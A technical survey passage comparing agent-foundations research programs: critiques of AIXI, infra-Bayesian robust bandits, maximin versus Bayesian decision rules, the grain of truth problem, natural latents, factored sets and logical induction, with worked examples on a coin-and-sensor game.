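Infra-Bayesianism is meant to correct AIXI. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that running Solomonoff induction requires a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will stop, and that no hypothesis in Solomonoff's class contains one. Since AIXI runs Solomonoff induction, none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI itself.

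Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, expect some form of the simplicity prior to survive in infra-Bayesian agents, but they object to AIXI applying it to programs that output the agent's own observations. Scientists call a theory simple when its basic equations are simple, but AIXI's programs must also contain "bridge rules" that locate the agent in the universe and turn physical states into observations such as camera pixels. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. They also note that "every pixel is black" is a simple event from the agent's point of view. A hypothesis in which physics changes when someone throws a towel over the camera is therefore only slightly longer than one in which it doesn't, so AIXI must give it non-negligible probability.

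One reply is that a thousand-bit bridge rule adds at most a thousand bits to a predictor's total loss, which is not much over a lifetime. Kosoy and Appel answer that an agent learning to act can lose far more. An agent that must find an n-bit password by trial and error needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, although the password adds only n bits to the hypothesis.

### Missing probability as imprecise belief

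Universal AI theorists have reached credal sets by a different route, starting from the programs that stop producing output. Suppose the mixture assigns probability 0.6 to the next bit being 1, 0.3 to its being 0, and the remaining 0.1 to programs that never produce another bit. A common interpretation is that the sequence ends with probability 0.1, which for an agent means death. Solomonoff instead rescaled the probabilities of 1 and 0 to sum to 1, which here gives 2/3 and 1/3. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating the missing 0.1 as total ignorance. The agent's belief is then a credal set in which the probability of a 1 can be anything from 0.6 to 0.7.

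Policies can be valued with the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to non-additive probabilities. By an existing theorem, this integral equals the lowest expected value in the credal set, so a bet that pays 1 if the next bit is 1 is worth 0.6. Infra-Bayesianism uses the same lower expectation.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value function. The worst continuation of any history is then zero reward forever, which has the same value as death, so in this case AIXI already applies maximin to its missing probability.

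The two interpretations can lead to different choices when a reward of 0 is impossible. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 each round and never ends the interaction, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in round t has weight 2^−t, so always taking action 1 has value 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 has value 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. If it means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 per round, so always taking action 2 has value 4/3 and the agent prefers action 2.

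Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death, but they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Their credal set also covers only uncertainty about what the stalled programs would have predicted, so it doesn't protect the agent from a world that none of its programs describes. Infra-Bayesianism was designed for that problem.

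### Natural latents for single strings

Wentworth and Lorell's agreement theorem assumes that Alice and Bob share a probability distribution. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives a version that needs only strings and a Turing machine. In its example, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender brings what the customer expected. Both are Solomonoff inductors, and the puzzle is how they agree on a category after a single example.

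Let the strings x₁, …, xₙ describe individual drinks. The two conditions on a latent now concern compression:

- **Mediation:** a string L, together with a separate string of details for each drink, is an approximately shortest description of all the drinks jointly.
- **Redundancy:** for each drink on its own, a string M plus some details is an approximately shortest description of that drink.

L must contain any information relevant to more than one drink, since otherwise the joint description would have to repeat it. M can contain only information present in every drink, since anything else would make some description too long. By the theorem, a short program can compute M from L, where "short" allows for the slack in the two conditions plus logarithmic terms. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, a short program can compute either string from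 the other. The proof uses the same diagrams and Dangly Bit Lemma as the probabilistic version, with complexities in place of entropies.

When there are several kinds of drink, the inductors look for a way to sort the drinks into groups so that each group has a non-empty natural latent and different groups share no information. If such a sorting exists, it is unique up to approximation, so both inductors will find it. Wentworth and Lorell don't guarantee that it exists.

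The inductors no longer have to share a distribution, but they must share a Turing machine, including any background knowledge it can access, and a division of the world into individual drinks. The invariance theorem suggests that two different machines would also work, with the length of an interpreter added to the errors. That length could easily exceed the amount of information in the category "this kind of drink", in which case the theorem about the inductors would guarantee nothing.

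### The grain of truth problem

A Bayesian learner has a "grain of truth" in its prior when realizability holds. This is hard to achieve when the world contains other learners. For example, two AIXIs in the same world are not guaranteed to have each other among their hypotheses. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategy for a learner uncertain which member of the class it faces.

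*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one class of strategies, a player cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. A Bayesian who expects an opponent of this kind should cooperate until a defection seems likely enough to be worth pre-empting, and then defect for good, which is also a strategy in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the Bayesian's best strategy is no longer in the class.

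Their solution uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that may themselves consult the oracle. Each query asks whether a given machine, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

This freedom avoids a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules then permit a random answer. For a machine that may never output anything, the oracle also assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1, in the same way for every program that queries it, which fills the gap that Wyeth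 and Hutter leave open.

Leike and colleagues prove that the class of all machines that can consult the oracle contains both the Bayesian mixture over that class and an optimal policy against the mixture. An agent can therefore assign nonzero probability to meeting agents as powerful as itself. The oracle is uncomputable but "limit computable", meaning an algorithm can produce answers that eventually settle on the right ones, although nobody can tell when they have.

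A grain of truth does not guarantee that agents learn to play well. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesians who play matching pennies without knowing the game. One always shows the same side, and the other wins two thirds of the time with a fixed repeating pattern. Each could do better, but neither experiments because, under its prior, any deviation probably leads to zero reward forever. Agents do converge to an approximate equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while.

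Researchers disagree about whether this settles the matter. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove a solution to the original problem, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed for Bayesian players in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues provide a solution. Yet in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak still call the problem open and ask for a "general and natural" class. The dispute is probably about "natural". Every agent in the construction has to consult the same reflective oracle, but more than one exists, so the agents must coordinate on one, which independently built AI systems might be unable to do. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by giving up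 complete hypotheses about the other agents.

### How much common ground this provides

AIXI gives these researchers a shared example to argue about. Kosoy and Appel can state a precise objection to it because its definition specifies which programs it weighs and how. Wyeth and Hutter also thank Kosoy for discussions of imprecise probability, so each side has engaged with the other's ideas.

The programs share less of the mathematics. Factored sets and causal influence diagrams use almost no algorithmic information theory. Renaming the outcomes of a factored set changes nothing in the theory, whereas description length depends on how the outcomes are encoded. Even within infra-Bayesianism, the simplicity prior is mostly a goal for later work. The efficient learner in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* uses systems of linear constraints as hypotheses, and its guarantee does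 not depend on program length.

Uncomputability and dependence on the reference machine also make each other harder to fix. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers the usual replies that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate and that computable approximations exist. But computable approximations need not converge. By Putnam's argument, each one fails on some computable sequence that another computable predictor gets right.

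The constants matter too. Suppose one language needs 20 more bits to describe a 0.7 coin than a fair one. If the coin really is a 0.7 coin, each flip favours that hypothesis by 0.119 bits on average, so it needs about 170 flips to catch up. A language that adds another 1,000 bits delays this by about 8,400 flips, but the invariance theorem treats the two languages as equivalent. Constants are a bigger problem for computing time. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) discusses a universal solver that is slower than the best specialised program by a factor of up to 2^ℓ, where ℓ is that program's length in bits. For a 100-bit program, the factor is about 10³⁰.

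A single round of the coin-and-sensor world produces two bits. Any interpreter is far longer than that, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the two bits depends almost entirely on the choice of language. Over a million rounds, the coin and the sensor share about 456,000 bits, and the choice of language hardly affects the total. Shannon mutual information is 0.456 bits per round in either case, but calculating it requires knowing the probabilities.

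## Should an agent be judged by its worst case or by its average?

Suppose the agent in the guessing game knows that the sensor errs independently of the coin, but knows only that the noise rate ε is between 0 and 0.4. Always saying heads still wins with probability 0.7, and copying the sensor wins with probability 1 − ε, so copying is better when ε is below 0.3 and worse when it is above. Three standard decision rules give this agent three different answers.

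A Bayesian puts a prior on ε and picks the action a with the highest expected reward:

max over a of E[r(a, ε)]

Under a uniform prior the average noise rate is 0.2, so copying is worth 0.8 and the Bayesian trusts the sensor. A maximin agent has no prior and compares the lowest expected reward of each action:

max over a of min over ε of r(a, ε)

Copying might win only 60% of the time, so the maximin agent ignores the sensor and says heads. The minimax regret rule has no prior either, but it scores an action by how far it could fall short of the best action b for the actual noise rate:

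min over a of max over ε of [max over b of r(b, ε) − r(a, ε)]

Always saying heads has a regret of 0.3 if the sensor is perfect, and copying has a regret of 0.1 if ε is 0.4. Randomising between them has a lower worst-case regret than either. An agent that copies with probability q has a regret of 0.3(1 − q) if the sensor is perfect and 0.1q if ε is 0.4. These are equal at q = 3/4, where the regret is 0.075.

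| Strategy | Average reward (uniform prior) | Lowest expected reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say heads | 0.7 | **0.7** | 0.3 |
| Copy the sensor | **0.8** | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Copy with probability 3/4, otherwise say heads | 0.775 | 0.625 | **0.075** |

The Bayesian's choice here depends only on the mean of the prior, and a mean above 0.3 would favour heads. The maximin choice depends only on the highest noise rate in the range, and the minimax regret choice depends on both the highest and the lowest.

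### Regret over many rounds

An agent that plays many rounds with the same sensor and sees the coin each time can estimate the noise rate. Learning theorists therefore study total regret over T rounds. If ε is 0.1, always saying heads loses 0.2 per round against copying, or 200,000 over a million rounds. A learner with a regret of √T would lose only 1,000 in total, or 0.001 per round. Whenever regret grows more slowly than T, the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

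The benchmark depends on what the learner may assume. In realizable learning, the learner is compared with the best policy for the true environment. Agnostic learning drops the realizability assumption and requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best strategy in a fixed class, whatever the environment does. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak explain that this is hard to achieve because some prediction problems that are easy in the realizable case become computationally intractable in the agnostic one, and because agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs an impractical amount of data.

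Much of this theory concerns bandits, named after slot machines. In each round the learner picks one of several "arms" and sees only that arm's reward. In a stochastic bandit each arm has a fixed reward distribution, whereas in an adversarial bandit rewards may change in any way, and the benchmark is the single arm that would have earned the most in hindsight. With K arms and T rounds, the best achievable regret is of order √(KT) in both cases. This bound is useless when there are infinitely many arms, and a useful one then requires rewards to vary across arms in some regular way, such as linearly.

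### Robust bandits

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an example that fits neither model. Every day an algorithm sets the durations of a city's traffic lights and then measures the traffic. Traffic depends on events around the city, and drivers may adapt to earlier settings, so the rewards have no fixed distribution. A small change in the settings might also cause a large change in traffic, so the rewards need not vary regularly across arms. Some facts may still be stable. In Kosoy's simplified city, residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how they will divide them between the beach and the cinema.

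Kosoy's imprecise bandits, which she and her co-authors now call robust bandits, can use such partial knowledge. Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) of outcome distributions to each arm x. One hypothesis, h*, is true, but the learner doesn't know which. In each round the learner picks an arm x, an adversary picks any distribution in h*(x), and the learner sees an outcome from that distribution. The adversary represents whatever the hypothesis leaves open and need not be a real opponent. The reward that a hypothesis guarantees is

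v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r] for each arm

V_h = max over x of v_h(x) for the best arm

and the learner's regret is

R_T = T · V_h* − E[total reward]

The sensor example shows how this benchmark differs from the earlier rules. Suppose each hypothesis sets a different ceiling on the noise rate, which may vary from round to round below that ceiling. If the true ceiling is 0.1, copying the sensor guarantees 0.9, so a learner with low regret must come to average at least 0.9 without being told the ceiling. A maximin agent that treats the whole range from 0 to 0.4 as one credal set would stay at 0.7 forever. A Bayesian would need a prior over ceilings and over how the noise rate varies below them, whereas a robust regret bound holds for every hypothesis in the class.

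Minimax regret is stricter because it compares the learner with the best action for the actual noise rate. Suppose the sensor is perfect, but the learner's only hypothesis is a ceiling of 0.4 on the sensor's error rate. Always saying heads then earns 0.3 less per round than the best action, but its robust regret is zero. Adding hypotheses with lower ceilings reduces this gap. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret on all of them must approach the highest reward that any true one guarantees. If the sensor never errs more than 10% of the time, ceilings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are all true, and the learner must approach the reward guaranteed by the 0.1 ceiling.

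### From regret bounds to an efficient learner

Kosoy's 2024 algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the set. If each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy, regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, but it does depend on the dimension of the hypothesis space and on the angle at which the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. Learning is slow when the equations only graze the edge of that set.

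The restriction to equations is a limitation because partial knowledge often takes the form of an inequality. Kosoy constructs a family of problems with D-dimensional arms in which the hypotheses approach inequalities and regret grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.9 for D = 21. The ceilings on the sensor's noise rate are also inequalities, but an adversarial bandit algorithm can handle the guessing game because it has only a few arms and the best arm in hindsight earns at least what the true hypothesis guarantees.

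Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to reinforcement learning in episodes by treating a whole policy as one arm and everything that happens in an episode as one outcome. They also found a criterion for which problems are learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. It uses the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret a learner may have to accept from hypotheses it can't yet distinguish from its current beliefs. A problem is learnable if this coefficient shrinks as some power of the estimation error and good enough estimates are available, and unlearnable if the coefficient shrinks too slowly as the learner's estimates improve.

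Their estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits when the market's forecasts contradict it, so forecasts that keep contradicting the true hypothesis would make its bettor richer than the market allows. The market also needs a pessimistic bettor that profits when forecasts of reward are too high. Suppose a hypothesis specifies only that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average. If the arm always pays 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but still consistent with the hypothesis, so only the pessimistic bettor would correct it.

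This method reduced the regret bound for robust linear bandits from quadratic to linear in the dimension of the hypothesis space. For robust reinforcement learning with a finite number of states, it reduced the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve √T growth in the reinforcement learning case.

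In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a class of robust bandits with a polynomial-time learner. Arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a system of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. The learner's regret over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary stochastic linear bandits are a special case, and any learner for them has worst-case regret of at least order √T, so the bound can be improved only by logarithmic factors.

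The learner has to discover which average outcomes y are possible for each arm x. Because the true equations are linear, the vectors (1, x, y) for all possible pairs lie in one linear subspace. The learner approximates the subspace with an ellipsoid that starts as a tiny ball and stretches in the directions it has observed. A simpler version of the algorithm works in blocks of n rounds:

1. For each arm, find the average outcomes that the ellipsoid allows. If an arm has none, choose it. Otherwise, choose the arm whose worst allowed outcome gives the highest reward.
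2. Play that arm n times and average the outcomes.
3. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.

An ellipsoid that is too small omits some bad outcomes, so the learner tends to overrate arms. This is useful, because an overrated arm either yields about as much reward as expected or reveals a new direction. The learner may never discover directions that the adversary never uses, but it doesn't need them.

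Each stretch more than doubles the determinant of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, so there can be only about log n stretches. A block that causes a stretch can add regret of up to order n. In the other blocks, noise adds about 1/√n per round, or T/√n in total. Setting n to T^(2/3) balances the two terms and gives regret of order T^(2/3). To reach √T, the learner checks the running average after every round, so it can end a block early if the arm's results are surprising. It also replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a penalty that grows with distance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

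Choosing an arm is the hard computational step, because the learner must find the arm whose minimum value over outcomes is largest. Convex duality turns this minimum into a maximum. The result is a quadratic problem with the same number of constraints in any dimension (nine in the simpler version), which a known algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient learner for any of these cases would imply that P = NP. The problem becomes NP-hard if the arms form a general polytope, if the equations contain products of three quantities instead of two, or if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list). In these cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where that step is easy but learning is still hard. The simplex result is the most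 discouraging, because finite lists of outcomes are so common. The coin-and-sensor world also has finitely many outcomes, and is easy only because the agent has so few policies.

### An implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. For each policy in a finite list, it computes the lowest expected reward over its stored affine measures. It then follows the policy whose minimum is highest and updates on what it observes. For bandits, it can compress its history into the number of pulls and rewards for each arm. When the agent had only one measure, its results in four two-armed bandits exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

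In Aryal and colleagues' first test of Knightian uncertainty, one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, whose probability of paying is never below 0.4, even if the first keeps paying more. Its worst-case regret is lower than that of Bayesian agents who are certain that each probability is at a particular end of its range. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm. The experiment therefore shows that a bad prior can hurt, but it doesn't distinguish maximin from averaging over a sensible prior.

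Their "trap bandit" is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. That is all it has to learn if the world is safe, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm is also a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, but an ordinary prior about which arm is the 0.7 arm.

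| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a well-informed Bayesian in dangerous worlds and did much better than a badly misinformed one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 99 times that of the Bayesian. These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a trap that springs on 1% of pulls, giving each pull of the trapped arm an expected loss of 9.6. So in a typical safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent identified the arm with the higher reward and avoided it on 99 of 100 pulls.

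The Bayesian's prior didn't have to be accurate to prevent the heavy losses. With the same figures, a Bayesian should avoid the better-paying arm if it assigns a risky world a probability above 4%, so a prior of 5% instead of 1% would have been enough.

Whether the agent's caution counts as a failure also depends on how one divides the possibilities into hypotheses. If "safe" and "risky" are separate hypotheses in a robust bandit, an agent that always takes the worse arm in a safe world has a regret of 0.4 per pull. If they belong to a single hypothesis, as in this experiment, that hypothesis guarantees only 0.3 per pull, and the same behaviour has no regret.

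The implementation handles only stateless problems, where the agent's choice doesn't affect the situation it faces next. It also requires a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues say that their regret bounds are still linear in time, so the program does not yet have the learning guarantees of the theorems above.

### Arguments for and against maximin

Decision theorists have asked whether maximin is a rational way to choose. The usual defence of expected utility relies on an independence axiom, under which an agent that prefers bet f to bet g must also prefer a mixture of f and any third bet h to a mixture of g and h in the same proportions. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), require this only when h pays the same in every state of the world. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which an agent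 that is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Together with standard conditions such as transitivity and continuity, these axioms hold exactly when the agent maximises its lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. That set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all bets.

Ellsberg's urn shows what the weaker axiom permits. Mixing a bet on red equally with a bet on yellow gives a half-sized bet on red-or-yellow, and mixing a bet on black with yellow in the same way gives a half-sized bet on black-or-yellow. The maximin agent's preference between the red and black bets reverses once yellow is mixed into both, which violates full independence. It doesn't violate the weaker axiom, which only covers mixing with a bet that pays the same whichever ball is drawn.

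The theorem makes maximin about as respectable as expected utility, but it gives someone who rejects uncertainty aversion no reason to adopt maximin. It also doesn't help an agent choose its credal set, because Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from preferences the agent already has. Their axioms don't require the set to match the evidence.

Critics object that maximin is far too cautious. In the sensor example, suppose the noise rate could be as high as 0.31. Copying then risks losing 0.01 per round for a chance to gain 0.3, but a maximin agent still ignores the sensor. If the maximum were 0.29, it would copy. Its choice depends on the most extreme possibility in the set, however implausible. Deciding where the set ends can be as arbitrary as choosing a prior, and a small change in that boundary can affect the agent's choice more abruptly than a small change in a prior would.

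*Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*, a forum post, criticizes maximin through a character called Paranoid Perry, a Bayesian who assumes that ambiguity always resolves against him. The post grants that keeping the worst case in mind is appealing, but argues that Perry is irrational and that maximin is a bad rule for the same reason. In the sensor example, a maximin agent acts like a Bayesian who is certain that the noise rate is 0.4. The comparison is less exact across several decisions, since no single prior reproduces the maximin preferences in Ellsberg's urn.

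Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that an agent with a prior over many hypotheses can learn which tight ones hold, and so ends up pessimistic only about what it cannot learn. This answers the complaint about the sensor, where the agent can learn just by watching. It is less convincing for the trap bandit, where the agent must pull the higher-reward arm to find out whether it is safe.

The case against averaging is that an expected value is only as reliable as its prior, and a realistic agent may have no complete hypothesis to put a prior on. A worst-case bound needs only a hypothesis that correctly describes part of the world. The bound holds however the rest of the world behaves, which suits researchers who want to prove that a system is safe.

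Such a bound still depends on at least one hypothesis being true. An agent that relies on a noise ceiling of 0.2 expects to win at least 80% of the time by copying the sensor, but if the sensor errs in half the rounds, copying wins only 50% of the time. Raising the ceiling to 0.5 would make the hypothesis true, but copying would then guarantee a lower win rate than always saying heads, so the sensor would be useless.

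## Do the programs prove the same kind of theorem?

A regret bound limits how much an agent can lose by a given round. Many theorems from the other programs don't refer to a specific round, and some apply only if their assumptions hold exactly. These differences matter to anyone who wants to use one program's theorem in another program's proof. The main results come in four styles.

| Style | Example | Form of the guarantee |
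|---|---|---|
| Exact | Fundamental theorem of factored sets | If the premises hold exactly, so does the conclusion |
| Finite-time | Regret bound | By round T, the total loss is at most a stated function of T |
| Asymptotic | Logical induction | The error eventually stays below any chosen level, at an unknown time |
| Approximation-robust | Agreement theorem for natural latents | If the premises fail by a little, the conclusion fails by at most a stated amount |

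### What exactness costs

By the fundamental theorem, two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent in every distribution that keeps the factors independent. Let the coin show heads with probability p and let the noise rate be ε. The gap between the reading and the noise bit's actual joint probability and the one they would have if independent is

P(Y = 1, N = 1) − P(Y = 1) P(N = 1) = ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2p)

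This is zero for a fair coin but not for other coins, so Y and N are not orthogonal. For X and N, the corresponding gap is zero for all p and ε. The theorem's proof uses the fact that a polynomial that is zero throughout some open region is zero everywhere. This does not follow if the polynomial is only small in that region, so the proof does not extend to nearly independent variables.

Garrabrant can infer that the coin comes before the reading only if Y and N are dependent. The table shows how many rounds a standard statistical test needs for an 80% chance of detecting this dependence, with a 5% false alarm rate.

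| Probability of heads | Information shared by Y and N (bits) | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 130 |
| 0.6 | 0.011 | 540 |
| 0.51 | 0.0001 | 55,000 |
| 0.501 | 0.000001 | 5.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

The exact theorem applies in every row, and the inference about order is valid in all but the last. But after 1,000 rounds, two independent bits will appear to share about 0.0007 bits of information on average, just by chance. That is seven times what Y and N actually share when the coin's bias is 0.51.

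More data does not help if the premises are slightly wrong. Suppose the 0.51 coin's sensor errs after 10% of heads and 11% of tails. The coin still comes first, but X and N now have about 0.0002 bits of mutual information, while Y and N have about 0.0000003. With 30,000 to several million rounds, the test will probably detect the first dependence and miss the second. Garrabrant's argument would then imply that the reading comes before the coin.

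Researchers who infer causal graphs from data have met the same problem with faithfulness. In 2003, James Robins, Richard Scheines and colleagues showed that methods relying on faithfulness can find the right answer in the limit of infinite data. But if there may be hidden common causes, no sample size guarantees a low error rate for every faithful distribution, because some are always too close to a violation. Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes proposed a stronger assumption that makes uniform guarantees possible, under which every dependence implied by the graph must exceed a fixed threshold. In 2013, Caroline Uhler and colleagues showed that this assumption can rule out a large share of the possible parameter values, even for graphs of modest size, although exact violations of faithfulness make up a negligible share.

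Factored sets may be more exposed to near-violations than causal graphs, because every partition of the outcomes counts as a variable. Four yes-or-no variables have 16 joint outcomes, which can be partitioned in about 10 billion ways. Some pairs of these partitions are likely to be almost independent by coincidence.

### Bounds that hold at every round

Finite-time bounds avoid this difficulty by measuring what a mistake costs. A textbook example is the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which picks among K policies at random and makes each policy exponentially less likely as its past losses grow. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the algorithm can score every policy after each round, its expected regret over T rounds is at most

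√(T ln K / 2)

In the guessing game, the agent sees both the reading and the coin, so it can score all four policies. The bound on its shortfall is 8.3 wins after 100 rounds and 833 after a million. The bound guarantees an average shortfall below 0.01 wins per round once T reaches about 7,000 rounds. If two policies are almost equally good, the agent may take a long time to tell them apart, but it loses little by confusing them. The bounds for robust bandits also grow as √T, with larger constants and logarithmic factors.

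### Why logical induction has no deadline

Ordinary probability theory has no place for a reasoner who knows exactly what a program computes but has not had time to run it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, asked how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, and answered with an imaginary stock market:

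1. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on day n is that day's price.
2. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
3. Traders buy and sell at the listed prices. Each trader is an algorithm that produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.
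4. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth never falls below some fixed floor but rises without limit. "Possible" here covers every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.

A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits. Traders' strategies must vary continuously with prices, because otherwise some sentences would have no stable price. For example, one sentence states that its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. If the trader's strategy were continuous, there would be a price at which the trader did neither.

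Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. They also proved that it learns patterns before it can verify them. If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

even if the proofs get longer so quickly that the deductive process falls further and further behind. For example, a program may always output 0, 1 or 2 without anyone being able to prove this in general. The market will learn to expect one of those outputs on input n by day n, although running the program could take far longer.

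The proof uses a hypothetical trader who buys a share of φₙ when its price is below 99 cents, waits for the deductive process to publish φₙ, and then repeats. The trader earns at least a cent each time and never has more than a dollar at risk. If the price of φₙ on day n were below 99 cents infinitely often, these profits would grow without limit and the trader would exploit the market. So the price can be that low only finitely often.

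Finitely often could still mean a trillion times. The definition forbids only unlimited profit, so a trader could make a trillion dollars as long as its profit eventually stops growing. *Logical Induction* also proves that a logical inductor is still one after its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A logical inductor could therefore give every theorem probability 0 for its first billion days.

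No analysis can supply a general deadline. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above any chosen level below $1. We could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a missed deadline. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, Garrabrant and colleagues show that its price settles below $1, so it eventually misses the deadline for some level. One of the searches would always end, so together they would decide whether any sentence is provable. No algorithm can do this for theories that can describe arbitrary computations.

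Their particular algorithm does satisfy one finite bound, though not a useful one. It pools the traders, gives those further down its list exponentially less weight, and sets prices so that the pool never gains more than $1. If trader number k never risks more than b dollars, it can therefore gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars after joining on day k. For the hundredth trader risking one dollar, that is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. The bound also doesn't limit how long the profits take, since a trade may pay off only when a proof arrives.

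Conversely, Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, but its loss bound holds for sequences of any length. Whether an algorithm is computable and whether its guarantee has a usable rate are therefore separate questions.

### Errors that add up

The bound in the agreement theorem for natural latents is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors, so the theorem is exact when all three are zero. For the two batches of 1000 coin flips, the bound was 0.058 bits. If the batches still shared 0.0002 bits of information given the coin's bias, the bound would rise by 0.0002 bits. A dependence of the same size between X and N was enough to reverse Garrabrant's inference.

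KL divergence suits this style because it adds over the steps of a proof and across independent parts of a system. A model that treats the 0.7 coin as fair has an error of 0.119 bits for one flip and 11.9 bits for a hundred, so a researcher can study each part separately and sum the results. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Wentworth and Lorell's program has since used for one theorem, is 0.030 bits for one flip but never exceeds 1 bit, however many flips there are.

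Many small additive errors add up to a large one. A system with a million independent parts, each with an error of 0.001 bits, has a total error of 1,000 bits. That may be negligible if the parts share far more information, but a bound of 1,000 bits is useless for a concept that contains only 50 bits.

### Why results of different styles do not chain

To prove that a trained AI system will end up with a concept that people share, a researcher would need one theorem that bounds the system's prediction error and another that turns this bound into a bound on the difference between concepts. A lemma by Wentworth and Lorell could help connect the two. If a model Q satisfies a diagram exactly, and the true distribution P has D(P‖Q) ≤ ε, then P satisfies the diagram with an error of at most ε. For example, if a model treats two sensors as independent given the coin and D(P‖Q) is at most 0.01 bits,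 the real sensors share at most 0.01 bits of information given the coin.

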